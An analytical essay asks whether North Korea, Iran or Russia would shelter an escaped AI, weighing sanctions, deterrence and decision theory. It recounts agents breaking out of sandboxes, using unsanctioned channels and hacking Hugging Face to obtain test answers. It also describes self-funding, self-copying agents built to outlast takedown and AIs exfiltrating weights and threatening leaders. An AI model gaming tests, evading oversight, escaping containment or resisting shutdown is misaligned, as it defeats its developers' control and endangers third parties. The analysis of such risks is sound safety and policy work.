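# Whether heavily sanctioned states have anything left to lose by hosting a rogue AI

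## Rogue AI, state hosts and sanctions

North Korea, Iran and Russia are among the most heavily sanctioned states in the world. Would any of them lose much more by sheltering an AI that had escaped human control?

No government is known to have hosted a rogue AI. The question has become practical because in 2026 AI systems repeatedly escaped the computers meant to contain them, and because these three states are already under economic sanctions, the penalty governments usually impose when a state shelters something dangerous.

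### What counts as a rogue AI

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes and that no human or institution controls. A model that cheats on a test acts against its developer's wishes, but it isn't rogue if the developer can still switch it off. *Q&A* (2026), from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, similarly defines "loss of control" as a model departing so far from its authorised constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or limit the undesired results.

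The definition of "rogue" above depends on who can stop the system. It doesn't require rebellion, malice or consciousness. A program with a long-running objective has a reason to keep its access to computers and money simply because it would fail at the objective without them. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) rejects the word as an anthropomorphism that suits headlines and hides the real issues. That criticism is fair where the word suggests rebellion or malice.

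Whether an AI can be stopped depends on who controls its weights and its compute. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity needed to run the model. As long as every copy of the weights is on machines the developer owns, the developer can stop the AI by turning those machines off.

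This was still true in the best-documented incident so far, in which models belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for others. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, during training, when agents (running copies of a model, each working on its own task) found that they could leave notes for one another on an internal server meant only for installing software. By 26 May an agent had got the server to fetch material from the internet for it. OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July after heavy agent activity crashed it, but by 8 July the agents had restored both the message board and the internet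 connection.

Within days, agents broke into Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent pieced together 14 Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the other agents. On 11 July agents used two previously unknown software flaws to extract secrets and run commands on Hugging Face's machines, and by the next day they had administrator-level access to several of its computer clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July. The company then began stopping the test runs and later quarantined the weights of the internal research model that had done most of the damage.

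The agents were trying to get test answers. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents looked at the board and declined to take part. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside investigation by two of the evaluation group's staff members and a Redwood Research contractor, also describes a hack that agents coordinated over several days on an unsanctioned message board.

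The agents did not copy their weights to outside machines or try to rent replacement computers. They got into other companies' systems but ran the whole time on hardware that OpenAI could switch off. They therefore met the first half of the definition of a rogue AI but not the second, or met the second only while nobody who could stop them understood what was happening. An AI in that position has no use for a foreign protector. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) similarly separates breaking into systems and breaking out of containment, which have both happened, from full escape, which remains hypothetical.

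### An AI that pays for its own compute

Full escape would mean that the weights run somewhere the developer cannot reach, and that someone or something pays to keep them running. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact account of what this takes. It defines a self-sovereign agent by four properties. Such an agent works without real-time human oversight. It acquires and spends enough money or computing credit to keep itself going without a fixed human sponsor. It can move or copy itself between computers, so that no single actor can easily shut it down. It can also change its methods when conditions change.

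They arrange these properties as a ladder of four levels. A level 1 agent uses tools and works for long stretches, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts and computers, and revoking them ends it. Level 2 begins when the agent breaks even:

E[R] ≥ C

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over a day or a week, and C is its total running cost over the same period: running the model, paying for outside tools, renting servers and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. A level 2 agent can have plenty of money and still be shut down if its only hosting provider closes its account. A level 3 agent avoids this by starting new copies of itself elsewhere, and the copies persist if it starts new ones faster than others take them down. If it starts six working copies a week, it will spread if it loses five and eventually disappear if it loses seven. A level 4 agent can also rewrite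 its own strategies and code as platforms learn to block it.

Qu and colleagues argue that most of what a self-supporting AI agent needs already exists. An agent can control a cryptocurrency wallet by holding its cryptographic key, without proving its identity, and some sellers of computing and AI services accept cryptocurrency. They cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, which is far less than it costs to run a frontier model around the clock. They acknowledge this gap and note that most tests of an agent's earning power set it a single isolated task. A self-supporting agent would have to earn continuously in changing markets, deal with websites that demand identity checks, and resist people who try to trick it into handing over its funds.

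Self-sovereign and rogue are separate properties. A developer might release a self-sovereign agent on purpose, for profit or as an experiment, and the agent might then earn money honestly. The hosting question concerns a system with both properties, one that supports itself and acts against its developer's wishes.

*Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is the most direct treatment from a security standpoint. *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI agent and so a weak source, summarises the report's classification of agents. A "persistent" agent runs outside human control but pursues a fixed goal that it could in principle finish, while a "sovereign" agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. An agent has minimal sovereignty if it can keep its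 model and compute running and revise its own goals. Expanded sovereignty adds five more capabilities, including acquiring resources and resisting shutdown. The description attached to Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) supports the central distinction between agents that go rogue on a task and agents that never stop.

According to Hermes, the report places the summer 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta on the persistent side of that line, and says sovereign agents will be possible soon if they are not already. No rogue AI is publicly known to have moved its weights beyond its developer's reach and supported itself there. The closest cases are a few experiments in which people deliberately released small agents that held cryptocurrency and copied themselves. One population lasted five generations.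 These agents were not rogue, because their makers meant them to run free. An undetected case is possible and would be hard to rule out.

### Why such a system would have a use for a host

Ordinary malicious software, such as a computer worm, costs almost nothing to spread because it uses very little of each machine it infects. But every copy of a large AI model needs expensive chips and a steady supply of power to run and cool them, and somebody has to pay for this. This running cost is the only limit on the spread of a rogue AI that comes from the technology itself. People have to build and enforce every other limit, such as identity checks, account closures and police raids.

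A friendly government could loosen both kinds of constraint. If a state supplies the chips and electricity, it removes the agent's largest running costs, so the agent can break even with little or no income. State hosting would have an even greater effect on the race between copying and takedown. If nobody can shut down the state-hosted copy, the agent survives even when investigators find and remove every other copy, so it no longer has to copy itself faster than they can remove copies.

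In most countries a court can order a data centre to disconnect a customer, and police can seize the machines. An AI is not a legal person, so it cannot sign a lease or contest a warrant, and it depends on humans or companies to hold assets in its name. A government can provide a front company, ignore foreign court orders and tell its own police not to intervene. Cryptocurrency partly protects an AI's money, because no authority can disable a wallet at the protocol level, but it does not protect the chips, which have a physical location. Protection from seizure is therefore the part of the bargain that a state is best placed to offer, since overcoming a state's refusal usually requires force.

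These conclusions are inferred from what the technology requires, because no one has observed a rogue AI looking for a protector. An AI that could run on rented servers in many countries might do better without one. Relying on a host would again give a single party the power to shut the AI down, which is the weakness level 3 was meant to remove. The AI would therefore have reason to keep copies elsewhere, and a government that knew this would have reason to doubt how much control it had over the AI.

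A host is a government that knowingly lets a rogue AI run on computers in its territory and protects it from shutdown. If a rogue AI rents servers in Moscow under a false name, Russia becomes its host only if officials find out and shield the machines. A government that steals a model's weights and runs the model under its own orders is not a host, however dangerous the result, because it controls the system. To identify a host, other governments would have to show from outside that it knew about the AI and protected it. The clearest evidence would be its refusal of a specific request to shut down identified machines.

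### Three kinds of sanctions

Sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel meant to punish another state or change its conduct. Primary sanctions bind the people and companies of the country that imposes them. In 1995, for example, President Clinton banned Americans from nearly all trade with Iran and nearly all investment there. Once a country has withdrawn its own business from a state, it has none left to withdraw as further punishment.

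Secondary sanctions are penalties on people and companies in third countries that deal with the target. In July 2012 the US Treasury cut off Bank of Kunlun, a Chinese bank, from the American financial system because it had handled hundreds of millions of dollars for Iranian banks. The penalty had force because most international banks need access to dollars more than they need any one sanctioned client. The effect of secondary sanctions therefore depends on how willing outsiders, above all the target's remaining trading partners, are to risk being penalized.

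United Nations sanctions come from the Security Council and bind every member state. Resolution 2397, adopted in December 2017, limits North Korea's imports of refined petroleum to 500,000 barrels a year. A sanctions resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from the five permanent members, which are Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. Russia can therefore block UN sanctions on itself, and either Russia or China can block new ones on a partner.

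### The three states

People call all three states "maximally sanctioned". The phrase has no legal definition, and it rests on different grounds in each case.

North Korea has nuclear weapons, which it tested six times between 2006 and 2017. It counts as heavily sanctioned because UN measures prohibit most of what it used to sell abroad, including coal, iron ore, textiles and seafood. The United States has added a near-total embargo of its own.

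Iran's supreme leader, a cleric, outranks its elected president. Ali Khamenei was supreme leader from 1989 until American and Israeli strikes killed him at the start of the 2026 war. In March 2026 the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses the leader, named his son Mojtaba as successor. Iran has never tested a nuclear weapon and is not known to have one, though before the strikes on its nuclear sites it had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. The first Trump administration used the name "maximum pressure" for the sanctions it imposed on Iran from 2018, under which it also threatened foreign buyers of Iranian oil. President Trump revived the policy in February 2025, and that September the UN's earlier sanctions came back into force, over the objections of Russia and China.

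Vladimir Putin has led Russia, as president or prime minister, since 1999, and commands the world's largest nuclear arsenal. Russia is on the list mostly because of how many sanctions it faces and how quickly they were imposed. Within weeks of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments and their allies had blacklisted so many Russian people and companies that Russia overtook Iran as the country under the most sanctions. They had also frozen about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. The UN Security Council imposed none of these measures, and much of the world, including China and India, never joined them.

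## The argument that further punishment would cost these states little

The argument that North Korea, Iran and Russia would accept a rogue AI because they are already so heavily sanctioned has six steps:

1. A rogue AI could give its host something valuable, such as money, weapons research or military protection, that the host could not easily get another way.
2. Other governments would respond mainly with sanctions and condemnation.
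3. The host is already under most of the sanctions that other governments are able and willing to impose, and it expects them to stay whatever it does about the AI.
4. Hosting would therefore bring the state little punishment that it does not already suffer (from 2 and 3).
5. A government deciding whether to act weighs what the act would add to its troubles and ignores the troubles it would have anyway.
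6. So a heavily sanctioned government would host a rogue AI even for a fairly modest gain (from 1, 4 and 5).

The argument requires only that a state expect to gain more from hosting a rogue AI than it would lose from new sanctions, even if those sanctions could hurt it. Even a cautious government that made this comparison would choose to host. If it hoped to keep the AI secret, it could also discount the added harm by the chance that nobody would find out. The strongest form of the argument includes the claim that ordinary people bear much of the pain of sanctions, while stolen money and new weapons go straight to the government that makes the decision.

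### Who has argued for which step

The first premise comes from Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI. He described the bargain in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He imagined AIs that had secretly taken control of the servers they ran on but still depended on people for chips, power and labour. One of them could copy its weights out and approach the leaders of another country. It would ask for workers and infrastructure to build robots and server farms under the AIs' control, and in return it would offer technology that let the country catch up with the leading powers. Shulman gave North Korea as an example of a country "on the outs with the world system", and added China and Russia as great powers that might take the same deal. He did not mention Iran in this exchange.

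Patel doubted that even China or Russia would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies. He thought an AI might do better by posing as a criminal gang that needed a server farm. (A government fooled in this way would not count as a host.) Shulman replied that the AI would have plenty of arguments. It could immediately hand over some things whose value the government could check. It could point out that if this government refused, another might accept, or the leading powers would pull further ahead. It might also threaten to kill leaders who turned it down.

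He compared the situation to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire, in which most of the fighters on the Spanish side came from local peoples hostile to the Aztecs. The Spanish gradually subjugated those allies too. The comparison explains why a weak government might take the deal, but what happened to the allies is a good reason to refuse it.

Shulman expects a bargain because countries behind in AI want to catch up, and sanctions play no part in his reasoning. Steps 2 to 4, in which existing sanctions imply that further punishment would do little added harm, are therefore a reconstruction, as is the extension to Iran. The AIs he describes also negotiate better than any human and hold technology that he says may be "worth as much as the planet", whereas a less capable AI would have much less to offer.

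Other writers have imagined governments friendlier to rogue AIs without singling out sanctioned ones. In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional forecast, many countries make it a crime to pay or assist rogue AIs, while some welcome the extra labour. A companion post, *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, compares four other stories about escaped AIs. In its summaries, the AIs deal with an American president, criminal groups, cults or the survivors of a pandemic, but not with a sanctioned government.

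*The Fugitive Model*, a personal blog post by viniciuslisboafrederico, suggests that states competing for investment might one day let autonomous AIs own property and sign contracts. Shipping offers a loose precedent. Panama and Liberia profit from registering foreign ships whose owners want to avoid stricter rules elsewhere, according to an article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security. But both countries do this openly, for companies that trade with the whole world. A country hoping to attract investment this way has a reputation to protect, so its position is nearly the opposite of North Korea's.

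### What a host might gain

The simplest gain is money. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says North Korea has taken billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, and warns that a rogue AI could use the same methods. An AI that stole on North Korea's behalf would be expanding what the country already does. But Shulman points out that even tens of billions of stolen dollars would not pay for a military on a national scale.

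Research might be worth more, because sanctioned states have trouble hiring foreign experts. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) gives a rough idea of how AI changes the price of expertise. The three work at or with Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory. They imagine half a dozen mathematicians, each earning $20,000 a month, looking for a new way to break codes. At best the team might produce one promising idea a year, for perhaps a million dollars. AI agents can generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. A government needs only one that works, so the search could succeed even if nearly all of them fail.

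The calculation holds for problems whose answers are easy to check. A missile engine is different, because engineers still have to build and test it, and sanctions restrict many of the materials.

An AI might also help defend its host. Shulman expects advanced AI to improve weapons targeting and the search for hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers. He thinks an AI could quickly make its allies too dangerous to attack. For a government that fears an invasion or an air campaign, that protection could be worth more than stolen cryptocurrency.

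The benefit of hosting a rogue AI depends on how much better it is than the alternatives. Generous and colleagues note that open models, which anyone can download, are not far behind those of the leading companies. A government can run one of these on its own machines and switch it off whenever it likes. If the rogue AI can do only slightly more, the state gains very little by hosting it. Hosting also takes up chips that the government could use to run a model it controls, and a sanctioned state doesn't have many to spare.

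Neither side could enforce the bargain. The AI could stop delivering once it had its server farm, and the government could cut the power once it had the designs it wanted. They might get round this by trading in small instalments, so that neither ever had much to gain by cheating, but that would work only while each still needed the other. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that people could strike a mutually beneficial deal with a self-preserving AI too weak to overpower them. But the deal would probably last only until the AI was able to take over. A sensible host would therefore put little value on anything the AI promised to deliver later.

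### Marginal deterrence

The fourth step is that hosting would bring little added punishment. This matters because of a principle Cesare Beccaria set out in *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764). He argued that if two crimes do unequal harm but carry equal punishments, nothing discourages people from committing the worse one when it benefits them more. Economists call the discouragement that comes from punishing the worse act more heavily marginal deterrence.

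In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970, reprinted 1974), George Stigler writes that "marginal costs are necessary to marginal deterrence." He gives two examples. If the state executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, the penalty for murder gives an attacker no reason to leave his victim alive. If a thief will lose a hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take $5,000.

There is some evidence that real offenders respond this way. Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2017), in *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, combined the sentences of a representative sample of US prison inmates with 50 years of data on each US state's maximum punishments. They found that crimes tended to be less severe where penalties rose more steeply with the gravity of the crime. This is a correlation among individual criminals, so it applies to governments only by analogy.

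The analogy suggests that governments should hold some penalties back. *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) derives the best schedule of penalties for an activity that people can carry out at various levels of harm. It finds that at the lower levels the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm does, and that the law should permit some very minor acts. This advice comes late for North Korea, Iran and Russia, which are already heavily sanctioned. It also concerns less harmful acts, whereas the heaviest sanctions followed serious ones, including nuclear tests and the invasion of Ukraine.

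Stigler's theory also shows how a worse offence can bring a higher expected punishment even when the penalty can't rise. The expected punishment is roughly the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it, so a $1,000 fine with a one in ten chance of conviction counts as $100. The state pursues serious offenders more tenaciously, which raises their chance of being punished. Governments could likewise put far more effort into finding a hosted AI than into tracing an illegal cargo of coal.

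*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns that tracking down rogue AIs could be very difficult or effectively impossible, though in an optimistic scenario the AI would be in a few data centres that investigators could easily locate. A state that gave a large model a lot of compute would probably be closer to the optimistic case because, as Shulman says, giant server farms are few and identifiable. After finding the building, investigators would still have to work out what was running inside it.

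One important flaw in the comparison with criminal law is that a state under many sanctions, unlike a man sentenced to hang, may still face much more punishment. Governments can enforce an existing embargo more strictly, and they can refuse to lift one that the state hopes to escape.

### Threats and imposed sanctions

North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons through years of sanctions, and Russia has gone on fighting in Ukraine. Daniel Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, explains why such cases are misleading evidence that sanctions can't influence these governments.

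He starts with a simple game. A government threatens to cut off trade unless the target meets a demand. If the target refuses, the government must either carry out the threat or back down. Sanctions cost both sides money, so a target that would rather concede than suffer them should concede before they begin. If both sides knew each other's intentions, could adjust the demand to any size and acted rationally, every threat would succeed and nobody would impose sanctions. In practice, governments bluff, misjudge one another, distrust promises and quarrel over things they can't divide. The sanctions outsiders can observe therefore come mostly from cases in which the threat had already failed.

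Drezner tested this on 195 cases in which the United States used or threatened economic penalties over trade, labour or the environment. He chose these fields because American law makes the threats official, which leaves a record. He counted a case as a success if the target made a significant concession and carried it out.

| American demand | Cases | Success when the US only threatened | Success when the US imposed sanctions |
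|---|---|---|---|
| Lower trade barriers | 86 | 56% | 33% |
| Better labour standards | 33 | 58% | 0% |
| Stronger environmental rules | 76 | 92% | 53% |
| All | 195 | 67% | 42% |

The difference in the trade cases is not quite statistically significant, but the overall difference is. Threats work only on targets that believe them, so a government would not necessarily do better by never carrying them out. Some countries changed their environmental policies within days of American sanctions, once they realised that the United States had not been bluffing.

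Disputes over tuna fishing and import quotas are very different from a dispute over sheltering a rogue AI. Drezner argues that the same logic applies to security disputes, but he had far less evidence for them, partly because governments keep such threats secret. Only five of the 116 cases in the main collection of security disputes ended at the threat stage, and its compilers counted four of those as complete successes.

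Enemies are also the hardest states to threaten successfully. In the model in Drezner's *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998), a government that expects more clashes with the same opponent weighs future disputes as well as the immediate cost of sanctions, and fears that giving way now will weaken it later. All three of these states have that kind of relationship with the United States. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of foreign aid and sanctions threats, cites research by Bapat and colleagues showing that threats of severe costs are far more effective than threats of mild ones.

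If governments have few severe sanctions left to impose, a threat of more sanctions will be weak, as the argument supposes. But North Korea's refusal to give up its nuclear weapons under sanctions does not show that it would ignore every threat over hosting a rogue AI. It needs a rogue AI much less than a nuclear deterrent, so it might give up the AI to protect some trade or safety that it still has.

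### Why a cornered ruler might gamble

The argument so far has assumed that the ruler weighs risks calmly. A ruler in trouble might, for two well-known reasons, take a risk that isn't worth taking for the country as a whole.

The first is psychological. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and often take risks to avoid a loss that they would not take to secure a gain. In one of their experiments, 80 per cent of people preferred a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 per cent chance of gaining 4,000. When the same sums were losses, 92 per cent preferred the gamble, although its average loss was larger.

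Suppose a ruler's position was worth 120 before sanctions and is worth 100 today, but he still thinks of 120 as normal. A rogue AI offers him an even chance of returning to 120 or falling to 78. The average outcome is 99, slightly worse than doing nothing. In a later version of the theory, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that the pain of a loss grows in proportion to the loss raised to the power 0.88, so the second half of a loss hurts less than the first. Leaving aside the theory's separate adjustment of probabilities, the pain of doing nothing is 20^0.88, or about 14.0. The expected pain of the gamble is half of 42^0.88, or about 13.4, so he takes it.

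If he has got used to sanctions and regards 100 as normal, he refuses, because he sees an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 22, and in the theory a loss weighs a little over twice as much as an equal gain. The effect of sanctions on his appetite for risk therefore depends on whether he still hopes to recover what he lost to them. North Korea's government has lived with heavy sanctions for much longer than Russia's has lived with those imposed after the 2022 invasion, so by this reasoning Russia's may be more willing to gamble.

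Prospect theory may also count against the argument, because most people become cautious when the chance of a large loss is small. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, 83 per cent of subjects preferred a certain loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. A small risk of a devastating military attack is a prospect of this kind. The subjects were also individuals making hypothetical choices, and a ruler deciding with advisers over several months may behave differently.

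The other reason is that someone about to lose everything won't bear the extra losses from a bad bet, so he may take it even without any psychological bias. Economists call this "gambling for resurrection". In the 1980s, the owners of many insolvent American savings banks made very risky investments. If the investments paid off, the owners kept their banks, and if they failed, deposit insurance covered the depositors.

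In 1994, the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke applied the idea to leaders at war. A leader who expects to lose power if he accepts a moderate defeat may fight on in the hope of a lucky victory, because a total defeat would remove him from office just as a moderate one would. Hein Goemans later used similar reasoning to explain why Germany's leaders, who feared that even a modest defeat would bring revolution, kept raising the stakes in the First World War.

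A ruler might treat a rogue AI the same way. If he had a 20 per cent chance of keeping power without the AI and a 35 per cent chance with it, he might host it even if failure would ruin the country. But this reasoning applies to rulers who are close to falling, and sanctions alone don't put a ruler in that position. A secure ruler of a heavily sanctioned country still has his office, his wealth and his life to lose, and threats to those can restrain him as long as he believes compliance would keep him safe.

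### A decision rule

A simple formula brings these considerations together. The state hosts if

B > q(S + T + rW) + A

The letters stand for the following:

- B is the expected gain from hosting, beyond what the state could get without the rogue AI.
- q is the chance that other governments find out.
- S is the cost of added sanctions.
- T is the expected loss of trade if they find out, for example because a partner withdraws supplies.
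- r is how much discovery raises the chance of a military attack.
- W is the loss the state would suffer in such an attack.
- A is the expected harm that the AI itself does to the host.

A is outside the brackets because the AI could turn on its host whether or not anyone else learned of the arrangement. A includes only the harm that hosting adds, so Shulman's point that another country might accept the offer matters. If the AI will find a protector somewhere, a government that refuses still faces much of the danger and gets none of the benefits.

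The numbers in this example are invented to show how the terms interact. The regime's present position is worth 100, the gain from hosting is 10, and the chance of discovery is 0.5. W is 100, so an attack would destroy everything the regime has.

| Case | Sanctions (qS) | Trade (qT) | Attack (qrW) | The AI itself (A) | Total cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions only (S = 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Hosts |
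| All costs (T = 6, r = 0.1, A = 2) | 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10.5 | Refuses |
| Slightly lower added risk (r = 0.09) | 0.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 2 | 10 | Indifferent |
| Attack already likely (r = 0.02) | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6.5 | Hosts |

The six-step argument counts only the first row. Even if S is small, the argument may be wrong about what the state will do, because sanctions make up less than a twentieth of the total once the other losses are included. The second step is the weak one, because it assumes that other governments would respond mainly with sanctions. A supplier might cut the state off for its own reasons, an enemy might bomb the data centre, or the AI itself might harm the state.

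Rearranging the formula gives the added risk of attack at which the state is indifferent:

r = ((B − A)/q − S − T)/W

With B at 10 this comes to 0.09. If the gain doubles to 20, it rises to 0.29, so an AI that offers enough could tempt a state to run a very large risk of war. That supports Shulman's emphasis on what the AI can offer. But an AI able to offer twice as much would probably also be more dangerous to live with. If A rose by 10 as well, B − A would not change and the state would be no more willing to host. Secrecy also matters, because with r at 0.1 and the other numbers as in the second row, the state refuses when the chance of discovery is 0.5 but hosts once it falls below about 0.47. Generous and colleagues likewise argue that deterrence in general depends on the aggressor thinking that others might catch it.

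The argument is stronger in the last row, because r measures only the added chance of attack and can be small for a state already in great danger. If a government puts the chance of attack at 30 per cent and thinks discovery would raise it to 32, then r is 0.02, however terrible the attack would be. If it puts the chance at 95 per cent, r can't exceed 0.05. Such a government might also value an AI's military help more than a government in less danger would, which raises B. It could be willing to host a rogue AI even if it were under no sanctions and had a lot of trade to lose.

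A government that already expects war still has something to lose if its actions could affect what kind of war it faces. It may expect a few nights of air strikes on its missile factories, but fear that sheltering a rogue AI would provoke an attempt at regime change.

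## How many sanctions are left to impose or lift

No government has imposed every possible sanction on North Korea, Iran or Russia. The table separates the sanctions that governments enforce from those they have adopted but don't enforce. It also lists the penalties they have refrained from imposing on third countries and the relief they could grant or refuse.

| State | On paper | Enforced | Penalties on third countries held back | Relief to grant or refuse |
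|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | UN bans on most exports, caps on oil imports, near-total US embargo | Weakly, especially in China and Russia | Many | Large in law, remote in practice |
| Iran | UN, US and EU sanctions | Strictly at sea, where the US Navy blockades the ports | Fewer since August 2026 | Very large, and briefly granted in June 2026 |
| Russia | No UN sanctions, wide Western ones with exemptions | Unevenly outside the West | Many | Large, including frozen reserves |

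### North Korea

The UN Security Council first sanctioned North Korea in October 2006, after its first nuclear test, and tightened the measures most sharply in 2017. By that September it had banned the country's main exports, including coal and textiles. Resolution 2397, adopted in December, banned exports of farm produce, machinery and timber, and imports of industrial machinery, vehicles and metals. It also gave other states two years to send home North Koreans earning money there, and capped the country's crude oil imports at four million barrels a year.

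The caps on North Korea's imports of crude and refined oil could still be lowered. In May 2022, after North Korea had resumed long-range missile tests, the United States proposed cutting both by a quarter. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution, and years of missile tests have not changed their position. They might vote differently over a rogue AI, which could threaten their own computer networks in a way that a North Korean missile doesn't, but that is a guess.

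There is much more room to tighten enforcement than to add new sanctions. *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026) reports that the UN's Panel of Experts, a team of eight investigators, documented hundreds of successful evasions between 2009 and 2024. Arnold, a former member of the panel, writes that Russia effectively abolished it in March 2024 by vetoing the renewal of its mandate. That October eleven governments, including those of the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to report on violations from outside the UN. The team can publish what it finds, but Russia and China don't take part.

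North Korean workers abroad should have gone home by the end of 2019, but the MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 are still working in at least 17 countries and that they earned the government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Most are in China. Another 15,000 to 30,000 were in Russia at the end of 2025, some building military drones and many holding student visas as cover.

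Each North Korean worker in Russia earns about $7,500 a year, and North Korea's government confiscates 80 to 90 per cent of it. If Russia obeyed the 2017 resolution and sent all the workers home, the government would lose roughly $90 million to $200 million a year. But Russia needs the labour, so it would do this only if it wanted the AI shut down more than it wanted to keep the workers.

Coal follows the same pattern. A South Korean human rights group and a British research firm found that North Korea's exports of banned coal and minerals had recovered via a shipping network that runs through China and Russia (AsiaOne, *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses*, 2026).

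Theft is harder to stop because it doesn't require a willing trading partner. In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. They had tampered with software Bybit used to manage its wallets, so staff who thought they were approving a routine transfer handed over control of the funds. The FBI blamed North Korea within a week. An MSMT report in October 2025 put North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts since January 2024 at about $2.8 billion.

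The Bybit theft was worth two to three times what North Korea's workers abroad earned in all of 2025, and about half of the country's annual export earnings before the 2017 bans. The thieves couldn't spend all of it, since laundering costs money and investigators can trace and freeze some of the coins. They also have to pass stolen coins through exchanges and brokers, which governments could pursue more aggressively. Arnold notes that North Korea began using cryptocurrency in 2016 and that serious enforcement came several years later.

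A rogue AI might help its host evade sanctions. Arnold points out that running a network of shell companies takes a lot of paperwork, and that evaders often get caught through errors in it. AI can now do much of this work. North Korean IT workers already use it to write job applications and disguise their faces in video interviews. In one case, an accomplice in the United States helped such workers get jobs at 309 American companies. An AI that could manage whole schemes by itself might recover some of the income that new sanctions took away. But a model under the government's control could do much of the same work.

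New names on a blacklist probably matter least. The UN was still maintaining its North Korea blacklist in November 2026, when it amended one entry, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026), a repost of the UN notice. In October, eleven countries and the EU issued a joint statement that backed continued enforcement and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions. A North Korean foreign ministry spokesperson called the statement a "strategic failure", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). A month earlier, the ministry had said that no new sanctions would block the country's development, but also that it would not tolerate efforts to curb its cooperation with other countries, according to Daily Maverick's *North Korea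 says new sanctions cannot block development, KCNA reports* (2026).

A sanctioned government has reason to call sanctions useless whether or not they are, so these statements are weak evidence. The complaint about cooperation is more informative because it concerns the partners through whom North Korea earns most of its money.

### Iran

When the Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, it kept a way to restore them, known as snapback. Any country in the deal could complain that Iran was seriously violating it. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to protect Iran the way they had protected North Korea in 2022.

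Britain, France and Germany began the process on 28 August 2025, citing Iran's stock of enriched uranium and its restrictions on inspectors. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the nine votes it needed, and the sanctions returned a month after the process began. They include an arms embargo, asset freezes and a ban on enriching uranium.

Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, refuse to recognise the UN sanctions restored against it. They argue that Britain, France and Germany had no right to use the procedure that restored them, and that the resolution containing it expired on 18 October 2025 anyway. The EU has restored its own sanctions on Iranian oil and banks, but another Security Council resolution against Iran would also do little if Russia and China refused to enforce it.

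The war has since restricted Iran's trade far more than snapback did. *US Treasury says its moves to isolate Iran's economy are working* (Shalal, 2026) reports that Iran attacked ships in the Strait of Hormuz to block oil and gas exports from the Gulf, and that the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports in April. In August the US Treasury opened a new sanctions campaign, Operation Economic Outcast.

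Between the two, Iran came close to substantial relief. American officials said in June that they had signed a memorandum with Iran. One said that the more Iran cooperated on nuclear inspections and stopped funding militant groups, the more it would be "welcomed into the world economy", according to Iran Herald's *Senior officials link sanctions relief to nuclear compliance guarantees*. Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Media Says US Draft Deal Includes 60-Day Nuclear Talks* (2026) reports that Iranian media described a draft providing for 60 days of talks and the complete lifting of US primary and secondary sanctions.

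Some of the relief arrived on 22 June, when the United States announced a 60-day licence for Iranian oil after Iran made commitments on shipping and inspections, according to Ynetnews' *US lifts Iran oil sanctions in first major step toward deal* (2026). The next day Iran said that the United States had also agreed to release $12 billion in frozen funds. Washington had not confirmed this, though American officials suggested that Iran would have to spend the money on American goods, according to The National's *Iran says agreement reached with US to release $12 billion* (2026).

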